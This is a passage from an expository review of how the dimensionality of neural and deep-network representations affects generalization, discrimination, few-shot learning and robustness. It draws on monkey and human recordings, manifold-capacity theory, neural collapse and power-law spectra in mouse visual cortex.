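A population that can implement every labeling can also respond to similar situations as if they were unrelated. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this problem in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*. Their model neurons received random connections from two sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, and fired when their total input exceeded a threshold. A readout of these neurons had to respond differently to similar combinations of inputs (discrimination) but consistently to noisy versions of the same combination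 (generalization).

The threshold controls the balance. If it is high, each neuron responds to only a few combinations, so similar combinations activate different neurons and are easy to tell apart. But a little noise in the input also changes which neurons respond. If the threshold is lower, noisy versions of one input produce more similar patterns, but so do inputs that the readout should distinguish. In the realistic cases they analyzed, the best compromise was a threshold at which each neuron responds to about a tenth of the inputs.

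Generalizing to a new situation is harder than tolerating noise. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measured generalization by training a readout on some conditions and testing it on others. The readout's accuracy on the untrained conditions is called *cross-condition generalization performance*. If the patterns are at random positions, a readout can separate any two groups of conditions it was trained on, but it does no better than chance on untrained conditions.

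The two abilities can coexist if the patterns form a slightly distorted square. Suppose the four sound-and-image conditions lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, and the "loud, high contrast" corner is lifted to a height h above the plane. XOR is separable at any height above zero. A readout trained to tell loud from quiet using only the two high-contrast corners, with its boundary midway between them, also classifies the two low-contrast corners correctly as long as h is less than 1. At h = 0.5, the readout still generalizes, and the margin for XOR is about 0.12, more than half of its value at h = 1. The patterns can therefore gain some dimensionality with little loss of generalization, but generalization fails if the distortion is large.

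Bernardi and colleagues looked for this arrangement in two monkeys that learned the correct action and the reward for each of four images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images switched without warning, which gave two contexts and eight conditions. After experiencing the new rule for one image, the monkeys performed above chance on images they had not yet seen in that context, so they were using what the conditions had in common. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus (a structure important for memory) and two prefrontal areas.

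There are 35 ways to split eight conditions into two groups of four. Bernardi and colleagues call the average decoding accuracy over all 35 splits *shattering dimensionality*. It was 0.70 to 0.75 just before the image appeared and 0.88 to 0.89 just after (chance is 0.5). Before the image appeared, decoders for context and for reward in all three areas also generalized to conditions they weren't trained on. Simulated data with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, adjusted to generalize equally well, had a lower shattering dimensionality in every simulation. The recorded activity therefore had more dimensions than it needed to generalize that well.

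The errors in this task match the earlier result less closely. Before error trials, generalization for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding of context showed no significant change, but its estimated drops were 0.05 to 0.07, with uncertainties about three times as large as those for generalization. The data therefore show a drop in generalization but can't rule out one in ordinary decoding.

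### Fewer dimensions after learning

Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex can also fall as performance improves. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two monkeys, starting from their first session with an XOR rule. The monkeys saw a color and then a shape. Blue with a square or green with a diamond predicted a reward, and the other two pairs predicted no reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. As they learned, they more often looked away when no reward was due, which ended the trial.

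Early in training, a linear readout could decode the color, the shape and their combination. By the last stage, color and shape were harder to decode, while decoding of the combination had not changed significantly. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the first principal component's share of the variance between conditions rose from 47 to 58 percent. After the monkeys learned a second pair of colors with the same rule, a readout trained to identify the context from one pair worked better on the other.

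Wójcik and colleagues suggest that differences in task and training explain the contrast with the object-sequence result. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the start, and only one combination of features mattered, whereas the object-sequence task depended on both objects, their order and the type of test. Wójcik and colleagues also tracked changes over weeks of learning, while the object-sequence study compared correct and error trials in trained animals. High dimensionality could help while an animal needs many distinctions and become unnecessary once one is enough.

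### The contrary case in human memory

In *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite prediction, that people tell similar images apart better when the brain discards dimensions. They used brain scans from an earlier experiment in which 48 people saw 642 pictures of everyday objects and judged each as new, old or similar to an earlier one. The critical pictures were "lures", which resembled an earlier picture but were not identical to it. For a lure, "similar" was the correct answer and "old" was an error.

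For each brain region, Zhou and colleagues computed the participation ratio of the activity evoked by lures and the corresponding earlier pictures. The scanner measured activity in voxels, cubes of tissue 1.8 millimeters wide. To make regions of different sizes comparable, they repeatedly drew samples of 100 voxels and averaged the results. They then took the participation ratio on correct trials and subtracted the ratio on error trials.

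People with a lower difference in participation ratio (correct minus error trials) were better at recognizing lures. The correlation was −0.37 in V4 and −0.36 in the inferotemporal cortex, two later stages of visual processing, and −0.39 and −0.44 in two parts of the hippocampus. No region showed the positive correlation that the expansion hypothesis predicts. These are correlations across people, so they do not establish that the participation ratio was lower on correct trials for the average person. Unequal numbers of trials are unlikely to explain the negative correlations. Good performers make fewer errors, and a small sample lowers the participation ratio, so the imbalance would push the correlation in the positive direction.

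The monkeys had to keep track of combinations of a few familiar objects, whereas the people had to notice a small change in a picture they had seen once. Zhou and colleagues expect compression to help most when stimuli overlap heavily and differ in only a few respects, such as color or orientation, but acknowledge that other tasks may favor expansion. The studies also examined different brain regions. In addition, a voxel pools so many neurons that much of their selectivity for particular combinations could average out.

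The same change in activity can move the measures in opposite directions. If activity becomes noisier on error trials, fewer labelings generalize to new trials, so the monkey measure falls, but the participation ratio of single-trial activity can rise because noise inflates it. Rigotti and colleagues checked that the variability of single neurons did not explain their result, but noise remains a possible explanation for the human result. Each lure appeared only once, so averaging over repeats could not remove the noise.

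## Object categories in vision networks: dimensions within and between classes

In the monkey experiments, each condition was one combination of objects, so the patterns within a condition differed only because of noise. The patterns for a category such as "dog" also differ from image to image, and neuroscientists call the resulting cloud around the class center an *object manifold*. Networks trained on photographs are convenient for studying these clouds because an experimenter can read their units without noise and show hundreds of images per class. Two mathematical theories predict a linear readout's performance from the shape of the clouds. Each agrees well with its own measurements, but they disagree about whether more within-class dimensions improve or reduce performance.

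### How many classes a readout can separate

Cover's theorem counts the linearly separable labelings of single patterns. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, extended this analysis to clouds of patterns. Suppose a layer of N units responds to P classes, and each class receives one of two labels at random. A flat boundary separates the labels only if every member of every class falls on the side that matches its label. When P and N are large, whether such a boundary exists depends almost entirely on the ratio P/N. Nearly all labelings are separable below a critical value of this ratio, and almost none are above it. The critical value is called the *manifold capacity*, the number of classes per unit that a linear readout can separate.

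Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, give three simple cases:

- If each class is a single point, the capacity is 2, as in Cover's count.
- If each class consists of M unrelated points, the readout has to place M × P points correctly, and the capacity falls to 2/M.
- If each class fills a flat, unbounded D-dimensional subspace, the capacity is 1/(D + ½).

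The last result follows from Cover's. A class that extends forever in D directions will cross any boundary that is not parallel to all of them. A boundary that separates P such classes must therefore be parallel to P × D directions, which leaves N − PD of the N dimensions. In those dimensions each class is a single point, and a readout can separate up to 2(N − PD) points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives P/N = 1/(D + ½). With 4,096 units, a readout could separate about 51 classes of 80 dimensions each, or about 200 of 20 dimensions.

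Real clouds are bounded, so their size matters too. The boundary with the largest margin depends on only one point per class, its *anchor point*, which is either a member of the class or a weighted average of members. The anchor point changes when the other classes' labels or positions change. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky define the radius and dimension of a cloud from the distribution of these anchor points. The *manifold radius* is the typical distance of the anchor points from the class center, relative to the distance between centers. The *manifold dimension* measures how many directions the anchor points spread over. Unlike the participation ratio, it gives more weight to the members that constrain the boundary.

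Cohen and colleagues measured these quantities in AlexNet, an early image network trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photo collection. They took 50 categories at a time and used the 10% of images that the network classified most confidently. From the early layers to the last layer before the readout, the manifold dimension fell from above 80 to about 20. The radius fell from above 1.4 at the pixels to 0.8, and capacity rose. The predicted radius for unrelated points is √(π − 1), or about 1.46, so at the pixel level the categories had hardly more structure than random groups of images.

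Two controls support the conclusion that training produced the change. In a network with the same architecture but random weights, capacity barely improved. When Cohen and colleagues shuffled the images among the categories, the trained network showed no improvement from layer to layer. They also checked the theory by using random projections to reduce the number of dimensions until only half of the random labelings were separable. The capacities measured this way agreed well with the theory's predictions.

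The researchers replaced each cloud with a ball to test whether dimension or radius mattered more. Balls with the measured dimension but the radius of the pixel layer had 90 percent of the full capacity in early layers and 55 percent in the last ones. When the balls had the measured radius but the dimension of the pixel layer, capacity improved only a little. The fall in within-class dimension was therefore the main source of the gain in capacity, although the dimension rose in some intermediate layers before it fell.

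Capacity also depends on the positions of the class centers. If many centers point in similar directions, the classes form clusters, and random labelings that split a cluster are hard to produce. These correlations between centers decreased across the layers of the trained AlexNet. Randomizing the centers without changing the clouds raised capacity further, mostly in early layers.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a newer version of the theory with a simpler formula:

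capacity = Ψ × (1 + 1/R²) / D.

Here D and R are again a dimension and a radius based on anchor points, and Ψ, called utility, is a factor between 0 and 1 that is larger when clouds of a given size and dimension are easier to separate. Because these definitions differ somewhat from the older ones, AlexNet's values give only a rough idea of the proportions. The fall in dimension from 80 to 20 would multiply capacity by 4, and the fall in radius from 1.4 to 0.8 would multiply it by about 1.7. The newer theory also covers relations between clouds, and according to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), capacity is lower when different classes vary in parallel directions. Cohen and colleagues had found only a small effect of this kind in their networks.

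Capacity describes whether a readout can separate a given set of images, not how accurate it is on new images of the same classes. Cohen and colleagues expected a smaller radius and dimension to improve that accuracy too, but did not test this.

### Learning a category from a few examples

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) studied a readout that learns two new categories, a and b, from m example images of each. The readout averages the activity patterns of the examples in each category and assigns a new image to the category with the nearer average. It is linear because the points equally far from the two averages form a flat boundary. In their tests with up to about eight examples per category, it did about as well as a readout with the largest possible margin.

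The probability that the readout misclassifies a new member of category a is the area under the standard bell curve beyond a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). An SNR of 0 means 50 percent errors, 1 means 16 percent and 2 means 2.3 percent. The main terms of the ratio are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D × m) + O_b/m + O_a].

The terms have the following meanings:

- **R_a² and R_b²** are the variances within each category, added up over all directions.
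- **S**, the signal, is the squared distance between the two category centers divided by R_a².
- **(R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m** is a bias that arises when one category is more spread out than the other. An average of widely scattered examples tends to lie farther from its center, and so from new members too. The readout therefore misclassifies members of the broader category more often.
- **D** is the participation ratio of the variation within category a. It appears as 1/D in the noise, so a larger D means less noise.
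- **O_a and O_b** measure how much each category varies along the line between the centers. Each equals S times the share of that category's variance that lies along this line.

The 1/(D × m) term comes from chance resemblance between a new image and the examples. The new image and each example deviate from their category centers in some direction. If the two deviations point the same way, the new image looks closer to that example than it should, and if they point in opposite ways, it looks farther away. This effect is large when the space has few dimensions. It shrinks as dimensions are added, because two random deviations become almost perpendicular and the distances to the examples become nearly constant.

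If two categories have equal variance, none of it along the line between their centers, and there is one example of each, both overlap terms and the bias are zero and the formula reduces to SNR = ½ × S × √D. When S is 0.63, the squared distance between the centers is smaller than the variance within each category. Increasing D from 10 to 40 then raises the SNR from 1 to 2 and reduces the share of new images misclassified from about 16 percent to 2.3 percent. Using four examples per category at D = 10 would have the same effect, because only the product of D and the number of examples per category, m, matters here.

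The comparison keeps the total variance within each category constant and spreads it over more directions. If each new direction adds its own variance instead, going from 10 to 40 dimensions quadruples the total variance and reduces S to 0.16. The SNR then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the error rises from 16 to 31 percent. A higher participation ratio therefore helps only if the signal doesn't shrink too much.

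For the main test, Sorscher and colleagues used ResNet50, a deeper image network trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. They selected 1,000 other categories that were not in the training data, such as the coati and the numbat, and tested all pairs. The readout classified 98.6 percent of new images correctly with five examples per category, and 92.0 percent with one. Chance is 50 percent, and readouts from raw pixels or from an untrained network reached only about 50 to 65 percent. The new categories came from the same photo collection as the training categories, so the result is weak evidence about performance on very different kinds of images. The formula also predicted which pairs would be difficult, including pairs in which one category was misclassified much more often than the other. For example, when the choice was between two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the readout correctly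 classified 87 percent of the prairie gentians but only 44 percent of the plumbagos.

Across the layers of several trained networks, accuracy on new categories rose fairly steadily, but dimensionality did not. In the early layers, within-class dimensionality grew greatly and the overlap terms shrank. In the last layers, dimensionality fell again, but the centers moved far enough apart relative to the spread to more than make up for the loss. Comparing only the last layers would therefore show lower dimensionality together with higher accuracy, even though under the formula higher dimensionality improves accuracy when everything else is equal.

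Sorscher and colleagues applied the same analysis to recordings from macaques that had viewed 64 computer-generated objects. Five-example accuracy was 69 percent in V4 and 84 percent in the inferotemporal cortex. Dimensionality was lowest in V4, whereas in the image networks it was highest in roughly the corresponding layers. For the inferotemporal cortex, they estimated a within-class dimensionality of about 12 after correcting for the limited number of neurons, compared with about 35 in the last layer of ResNet50 for ImageNet photographs. Part of this gap may come from differences in the images and sample sizes. The macaque data contained only 50 images per object. By Chun and colleagues' formula (see the section on measurement), that alone would make a true value of 16 look like 12.

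*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) applied the same theory to a large set of human brain scans. Differences in accuracy between visual areas came from the distance between category centers, whereas in most layers of the image networks they came from dimensionality. Within-class dimensions can therefore help classification in principle without explaining why one brain area supports it better than another.

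### Why the two theories disagree

Each theory is right about the problem it describes. Manifold capacity depends on the least favorable members of a class, because a single member on the wrong side of the boundary makes a labeling fail. The few-example formula gives the average error on new images, so a rare outlier has little effect. For that error to be low, it is enough that the average of a few examples approximates the class center.

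If a class's patterns are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, a typical member lies about 1/√D from the center along any chosen direction, or 0.32 for D = 10 and 0.16 for D = 40. As D grows, the typical member therefore gets closer to the center along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but the farthest member stays at distance 1. A readout that has to classify every member correctly doesn't benefit from the shorter typical distance, and it has to keep the sphere clear of the boundary in more directions. With many classes, these constraints soon use up the available weights.

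The typical distance between the average of the examples and the center stays at R/√m as D increases. The readout still improves because the error in the average becomes less aligned with the new image's deviation from its own center.

The theories also assume different amounts of information about each class. Capacity applies to familiar classes, for which the readout can use the full clouds. The advantage of high dimensionality in the few-example formula disappears as m grows, because averaging over many examples removes the same noise. The remaining term is O_a, the variation along the line between the centers. Sorscher and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off, in which low-dimensional clouds let a readout classify more familiar categories and high-dimensional clouds let it learn new ones from fewer examples. How brains balance the two is an open question.

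### Neural collapse

Training can push the separation of familiar classes to an extreme. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven datasets and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They observed four changes in the last layer, which they called *neural collapse*:

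1. The patterns of each class converge on their class center, so the variation within classes approaches zero.
2. The class centers, measured from their common average, become equally long and equally far apart, with the largest angles that this allows.
3. The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's center.
4. The readout's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class center.

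Three centers in this arrangement form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. C centers span C − 1 dimensions with equal variance in each, so the between-class participation ratio is at its maximum of C − 1. The centers of ten classes span nine dimensions, with angles of about 96 degrees between them. A readout can divide C such points into any two groups using C − 1 dimensions and a threshold, according to Cover's formula. The arrangement is therefore close to ideal for familiar classes, with maximal dimensionality between classes and almost none within them.

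From the point when training errors disappeared to the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median change was only 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell in three of the more difficult cases, including two of the three ImageNet networks, where ResNet lost about 1 point and DenseNet lost 2.7. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of collapse, since the networks' weights were also changing in other ways.

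Collapse is also less complete than the four points suggest. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it occurred for training images but not for test images in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Harder tasks leave more variation even among the training images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet.

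In smaller networks, the clouds can grow again during training. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2024) describes this in a two-layer network trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits. At first each class became more compact and the two centers moved apart. When about 10 percent of the training images were still misclassified, the process reversed, and the clouds slowly expanded and moved closer together. The remaining 800 or so difficult images caused the reversal, because it disappeared when Ciceri and colleagues trained the network without them. Leaving them out also raised the test error far more than leaving out the same number of random images. Tight clouds can therefore mean that a network has not yet learned to classify the hardest images. However, the study measured the radius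 of the clouds, not their dimension, and removing difficult images changes more than the geometry.

### What happens to new classes

Complete collapse would make some new classes impossible to tell apart. If a network learned only to tell animals from vehicles and mapped every animal, including ones it had never seen, to the same pattern, no readout could tell cats from dogs, however many examples it received. It is less clear whether partial collapse does similar damage, and Chou and colleagues review conflicting results. Galanti and colleagues showed in 2022 that collapse can extend to new classes if the network has learned enough classes from many images each. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that more varied and less correlated features improved accuracy when conditions changed.

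Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on one set of classes, such as CIFAR-10, varying depth, learning rate and other training settings. They then measured accuracy on new classes, such as those in the related dataset CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes often differed markedly on the new ones. Lower dimension and lower utility in the clouds of the original classes predicted worse accuracy on the new classes. These two measures were much better predictors than accuracy on the original classes.

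According to the capacity formula, a lower dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but it can also be a sign that the network will perform worse on unfamiliar ones. Chou and colleagues attribute this to overspecialization, meaning that the network keeps only the features its training classes require. They found the same pattern in published ImageNet networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights did better on new datasets in the models where they had higher dimension and utility.

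This effect is in the same direction as the one Sorscher and colleagues found, but probably for a different reason. The 1/(D × m) term concerns the clouds of the new classes and matters only when examples are scarce. Chou and colleagues measured the clouds of the old classes, and a readout with plenty of examples of the new classes would still fail if the network had discarded the features that distinguish those classes. The evidence is also correlational across networks, so other effects of the training settings could contribute.

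A network can make classes compact along the directions that separate them while keeping useful variation in other directions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image networks trained without labels, for example by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. For each pair of classes, they measured the variance of one class along the line between the two class centers and divided it by the squared distance between the centers. During training on a subset of ImageNet, this ratio fell from between ½ and 2 to between 1/32 and 1/8. The total variance within classes fell much less and sometimes rose for a while, so most of the variation remained in directions that do not affect the decision between classes.

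According to the formula of Sorscher and colleagues, this ratio determines the error that remains when examples are plentiful. If V is the ratio, the SNR approaches 1/(2√V). A ratio of 1/8 gives an SNR of 1.4 and an error of about 8 percent, and a ratio of 1/32 gives 2.8 and about 0.2 percent. These figures assume that the variation along the line follows a bell curve. Luthra and colleagues prove that, for any distribution, the error with many examples is at most 4V. This bound is looser, at 50 percent and 12.5 percent for the same two ratios.

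They also prove that if a network has little variance along the deciding directions of two unrelated tasks, those directions must be nearly perpendicular. Suppose images have eight independent yes-or-no attributes, such as red or blue and round or square, each represented along its own axis with the same distance between its two values. For a readout that sorts by shape, the other seven attributes are variation within classes. This variation has seven dimensions and a total variance of 1.75 times the squared distance between the two shape centers, but none of it lies along the shape axis. When examples are plentiful, removing it would not improve sorting by shape, and it would make the other seven attributes unreadable.

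Luthra and colleagues trained a network without labels on artificial images that varied in color, background, shape and size. The directions used to classify different attributes overlapped considerably at the start and became almost perpendicular during training. In such a network, whether a dimension is within-class or between-class depends on the task. A within-class participation ratio computed for one set of labels therefore includes directions needed to classify images by another set.

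## Mouse visual cortex: high-dimensional but smooth responses

The more slowly variance falls from one principal component to the next, the more dimensions a representation has. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) argued that this decline can't be arbitrarily slow, because a representation with too much variance in its late components reacts strongly to tiny changes in input. They proved a lower limit on the decay exponent α and found that the exponent for responses in mouse visual cortex is close to that limit.

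Researchers recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, while awake mice viewed 2,800 photographs, each twice. The variance of component n was roughly proportional to 1/n, so α was close to 1. If 10,000 components follow this rule exactly, the first ten account for 30 percent of the variance, but it takes about 3,800 to reach 90 percent. The participation ratio, computed earlier, is only 58.

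The neural responses still had a 1/n spectrum after the researchers whitened the images, which means filtering them so that their own components have equal variance. The researchers did this because photographs have a power-law spectrum of their own, with coarse patterns of light and dark varying much more than fine detail, and the neural spectrum might have just reflected that.

### Cross-validated principal component analysis

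Averaging the two presentations of each photograph would only halve the noise variance. Cross-validated principal component analysis uses them to cancel the noise instead:

1. Put the responses to the first presentation of every image in one table and the responses to the second in another, and center both.
2. Compute the principal components from the first table alone.
3. Project the patterns from both tables onto these components, which gives each image two scores per component.
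4. For each component, multiply the two scores of each image and average the products over all images. The result estimates the signal variance along that component.
5. Fit the decay exponent to these estimates. For the mouse recordings, the fit covered ranks 11 to 500.

Suppose an image's two scores are s + e₁ and s + e₂, where s is the signal and e₁ and e₂ are noise. Their product is s² + se₁ + se₂ + e₁e₂. If the noise is independent between presentations, the last three terms nearly cancel over many images, because they are positive for some images and negative for others. Squaring a single score gives s² + 2se₁ + e₁², and e₁² doesn't cancel because it is never negative. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, ordinary principal component analysis gives a variance of 5, and the cross-validated version gives 1.

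### The limit on smoothness

A representation is continuous if the change in activity shrinks to zero as the change of input does. It is differentiable if, for small enough steps, the change in activity is also proportional to the size of the step. Stringer and colleagues call a representation with both properties smooth. They proved that if the inputs vary in d dimensions, a smooth representation needs variances that fall faster than n^(−α) with

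α = 1 + 2/d.

The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many neurons. Morales and Muñoz (2021) restate the result in *Optimal Input Representation in Neural Systems at the Edge of Chaos*. In their version, a representation with α between 1 and 1 + 2/d can be continuous but not differentiable, and one with α below 1 is neither. They also tuned a reservoir to similar exponents.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the images are bars that differ only in angle, so d is 1, and that the components of the response are waves. The kth wave goes through k cycles as the bar turns through its full range of angles. It is k times as steep as a one-cycle wave of the same height, so its contribution to the squared change in activity for a small turn is proportional to k² times its variance. If the variance falls as k^(−α), the contributions are proportional to k^(2−α), and their sum is finite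 only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/d when d is 1.

Ten thousand neurons can represent about 5,000 such waves, since each number of cycles needs a sine and a cosine. At α = 2, the first ten waves carry 94 percent of the variance, but all 5,000 contribute equally to the squared change in the response after a small turn, so the first ten contribute only 0.2 percent of it. Nearly all of the change comes from finer waves that each have almost no variance. At α = 4, the first ten waves contribute 94 percent of the squared change too.

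With d input dimensions, the number of waves with at most k cycles grows as k^d. Component n therefore has about n^(1/d) cycles and contributes n^(2/d − α) to the sum, which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. The variance can fall more slowly when inputs have many dimensions, because there are many coarse waves before the fine ones begin.

Stringer and colleagues tested this prediction with simplified photographs, which they rebuilt from only four or eight adjustable patterns. As the theory predicts, the exponent was larger for images with fewer dimensions:

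| Images | Limit, 1 + 2/d | Measured α |
|---|---|---|
| Four dimensions | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Eight dimensions | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Original photographs (very large d) | Just above 1 | About 1.0 |

The exponents for the simplified images lie above their limits and in the predicted order. The order is fairly weak support for the exact formula, because any population whose responses to simpler images have fewer dimensions would produce it. The exponent for the eight-dimensional images exceeds its limit by 0.24, so the responses are only loosely close to the limit.

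### What the limit leaves open

Satisfying the limit is necessary for smoothness but does not guarantee it. For example, if every neuron in a population switched on abruptly when an image's brightness passed the same threshold, all of the population's variance would lie in one component. The spectrum would fall as fast as possible, but the representation would still jump at the threshold.

A smooth representation can also be very sensitive. The response sin(1000x) is continuous and differentiable, but it swings from one extreme to the other when x changes by about 0.003. The theorem guarantees that activity changes only slightly when the change in the image is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. A classifier's accuracy on slightly altered images depends on that size.

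Stringer and colleagues did not compare populations with different exponents on the same classification task, so their study does not show whether the exponent affects classification. The theorem does not address class centers, the spread around them or the margin of a readout. A representation could meet the limit even if its responses to cats and dogs overlapped.

A code that isn't smooth can also produce an exponent near 1. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (2026) analyzes recurrent networks whose units exchange discrete signals. Their representations are locally non-differentiable, yet the networks produce exponents close to 1 when recurrent and incoming drive are balanced. If cortical circuits work similarly, the measured exponent would result from how neurons communicate and would not be evidence of smoothness.

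### A different estimate from the same recordings

Cross-validation removes the noise from the variances but not from the directions of the components. Suppose the signal has a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along another, and the noise has a variance of 0 along the first and 10 along the second. The total variances are 4 and 11, so the method ranks the second direction first and reports signal variances of 1 and 4 instead of 4 and 1. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) shows that this error doesn't vanish with more images unless the signal and the noise share the same components in the same order.

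In simulated data that matched the seven mouse recordings but had a known exponent, cross-validated principal component analysis consistently underestimated the exponent. The error was larger when the directions of signal and noise were unrelated.

Their own method estimates the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on without computing components, then looks for the spectrum that fits all of these averages. The participation ratio uses the first two. Like the correction by Chun and colleagues, the estimates multiply responses to different images and from different presentations. This method recovered the true exponent in the simulations.

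When it was applied to the real recordings, the best fit in all seven was a *broken power law* rather than a single one, with variance falling with an exponent of about 0.5 over the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. The cross-validated estimates for the same recordings averaged 1.01.

A tail exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness limit if the images vary in more than ten dimensions, and the shallow start does not violate it because the theorem concerns only the tail. But the new estimate undermines the idea that the cortex has as many dimensions as smoothness allows. Pospisil and Pillow suggest that noise could explain the spectrum without appeal to smoothness. They cite older work by Atick and Redlich on the most efficient linear code, whose spectrum is flat when its inputs are clean and steep when they are noisy.

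The change in shape raises one measure of dimensionality and lowers another. The participation ratio is 1.68 times that of a 1/n spectrum, because the first ten components are more equal in size. But the number of components needed for 75 percent of the variance drops from 902 to 357, because the tail falls faster. In the 2025 journal version, Pospisil and Pillow describe the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested, which is true only of the second measure.

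The early components are also the most reliable. The signal-to-noise ratio of the first ten averaged 7.7 times that of a typical single neuron. A readout using these components would lose less accuracy to noise than one using individual neurons, although Pospisil and Pillow did not train a classifier to confirm this.

The method estimates the tail less directly than the first components. With exponents of 0.5 and 1.2, the first ten components supply about 80 percent of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and even more of the sums of higher powers. Most of the averages the method fits therefore depend little on the other 10,000 or so components, and the 1.2 estimate depends on the assumption that the tail is a single power law.

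Other recordings support a long power-law tail but do not settle its slope:

- Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, found an exponent close to 1 in macaques. They used the cross-validated method, with the bias that Pospisil and Pillow describe, and had only 166 neurons.
- *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, a conference abstract, reports a power law across more than 1,000 dimensions in both humans and mice, using another estimator that separates signal from noise.
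- *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports one over nearly four orders of magnitude in human brain scans.

Between ranks 10 and 1,000, variance falls by a factor of 100 if α is 1 and by a factor of 250 if α is 1.2. Both curves look like straight lines on a logarithmic plot.

### Pushing artificial networks toward 1/n

Experimenters can set the exponent of an artificial network, which they can't do in a mouse's visual cortex. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognize MNIST handwritten digits and added a penalty for departing from a 1/n spectrum. For each component from the tenth onward, they divided its variance by the variance predicted by a 1/n curve through the tenth component. The penalty grew with the squared difference between this ratio and 1, and ratios above 1 added a further penalty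 because they mean that variance falls too slowly.

They then tested the networks on images with added random noise and on *adversarial* images, in which an attacker slightly changes many pixels to cause an error. One attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. The other, projected gradient descent, takes 40 smaller steps and keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

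In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty greatly reduced the loss of accuracy under both attacks, even though the network was never trained on adversarial images. It also made the spectrum flatter, so the more robust network had many more dimensions. Smoothness by itself does not explain this result, because the variance of the ordinary network already fell faster than 1/n and so met the limit for smoothness.

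Deeper networks gave mixed results. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer alone did not improve robustness, but applying the penalty to all three layers did. In a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, a 1/n spectrum in the last layer was enough. When Nassar and colleagues whitened the middle layer of the fully connected network, which gives it a flat spectrum, the network became less robust, and restoring a 1/n tail in the last layer did not fix this. Robustness therefore depends on all the processing between the image and the readout, and the spectrum of the last layer alone does not determine it.

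Nassar and colleagues also compared their penalty with one that directly limits how much the error changes when the image changes. The direct penalty protected better against both attacks. It produced networks without a 1/n spectrum, so robustness doesn't require one. On images with random noise, the difference was smaller, and convolutional networks with a 1/n spectrum did better than those trained with the direct penalty.

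All these networks had a target exponent of 1, so they don't show whether 1 is better than other values. Nassar and colleagues chose it because they assumed that handwritten digits vary in many dimensions. If the digits varied in only ten, the lower limit on the exponent would be 1.2, and a 1/n spectrum would fall below it.

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, varied the target exponent and also measured accuracy on unaltered images. In a network with one hidden layer, accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 93 and 95 percent whatever the exponent. It exceeded the ordinary network's accuracy only with a weak penalty and exponents above 1.5, and was highest at an exponent of about 3. Robustness to both attacks depended much more on the exponent and increased with it, so representations with fewer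 dimensions were more robust.

Gerum and colleagues found that convolutional networks classified unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs most accurately with exponents below 1, which spread the responses over more dimensions. Robustness to attack peaked at an exponent of about 3, where the responses had fewer dimensions. On handwritten digits, lower exponents generally improved accuracy, and robustness had no clear peak.

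These results are hard to reconcile with those of Nassar and colleagues, whose most robust one-layer network had gained dimensions. The two penalties differ in that one acts on each late component and the other only on the fitted slope. Gerum and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty generally made their one-layer network more robust, so part of the benefit may come from penalizing the spectrum rather than from the resulting exponent. They conclude that networks that have learned a task well may have an exponent near 1 without the exponent causing their performance. However, their networks were small, and larger ones might behave differently.

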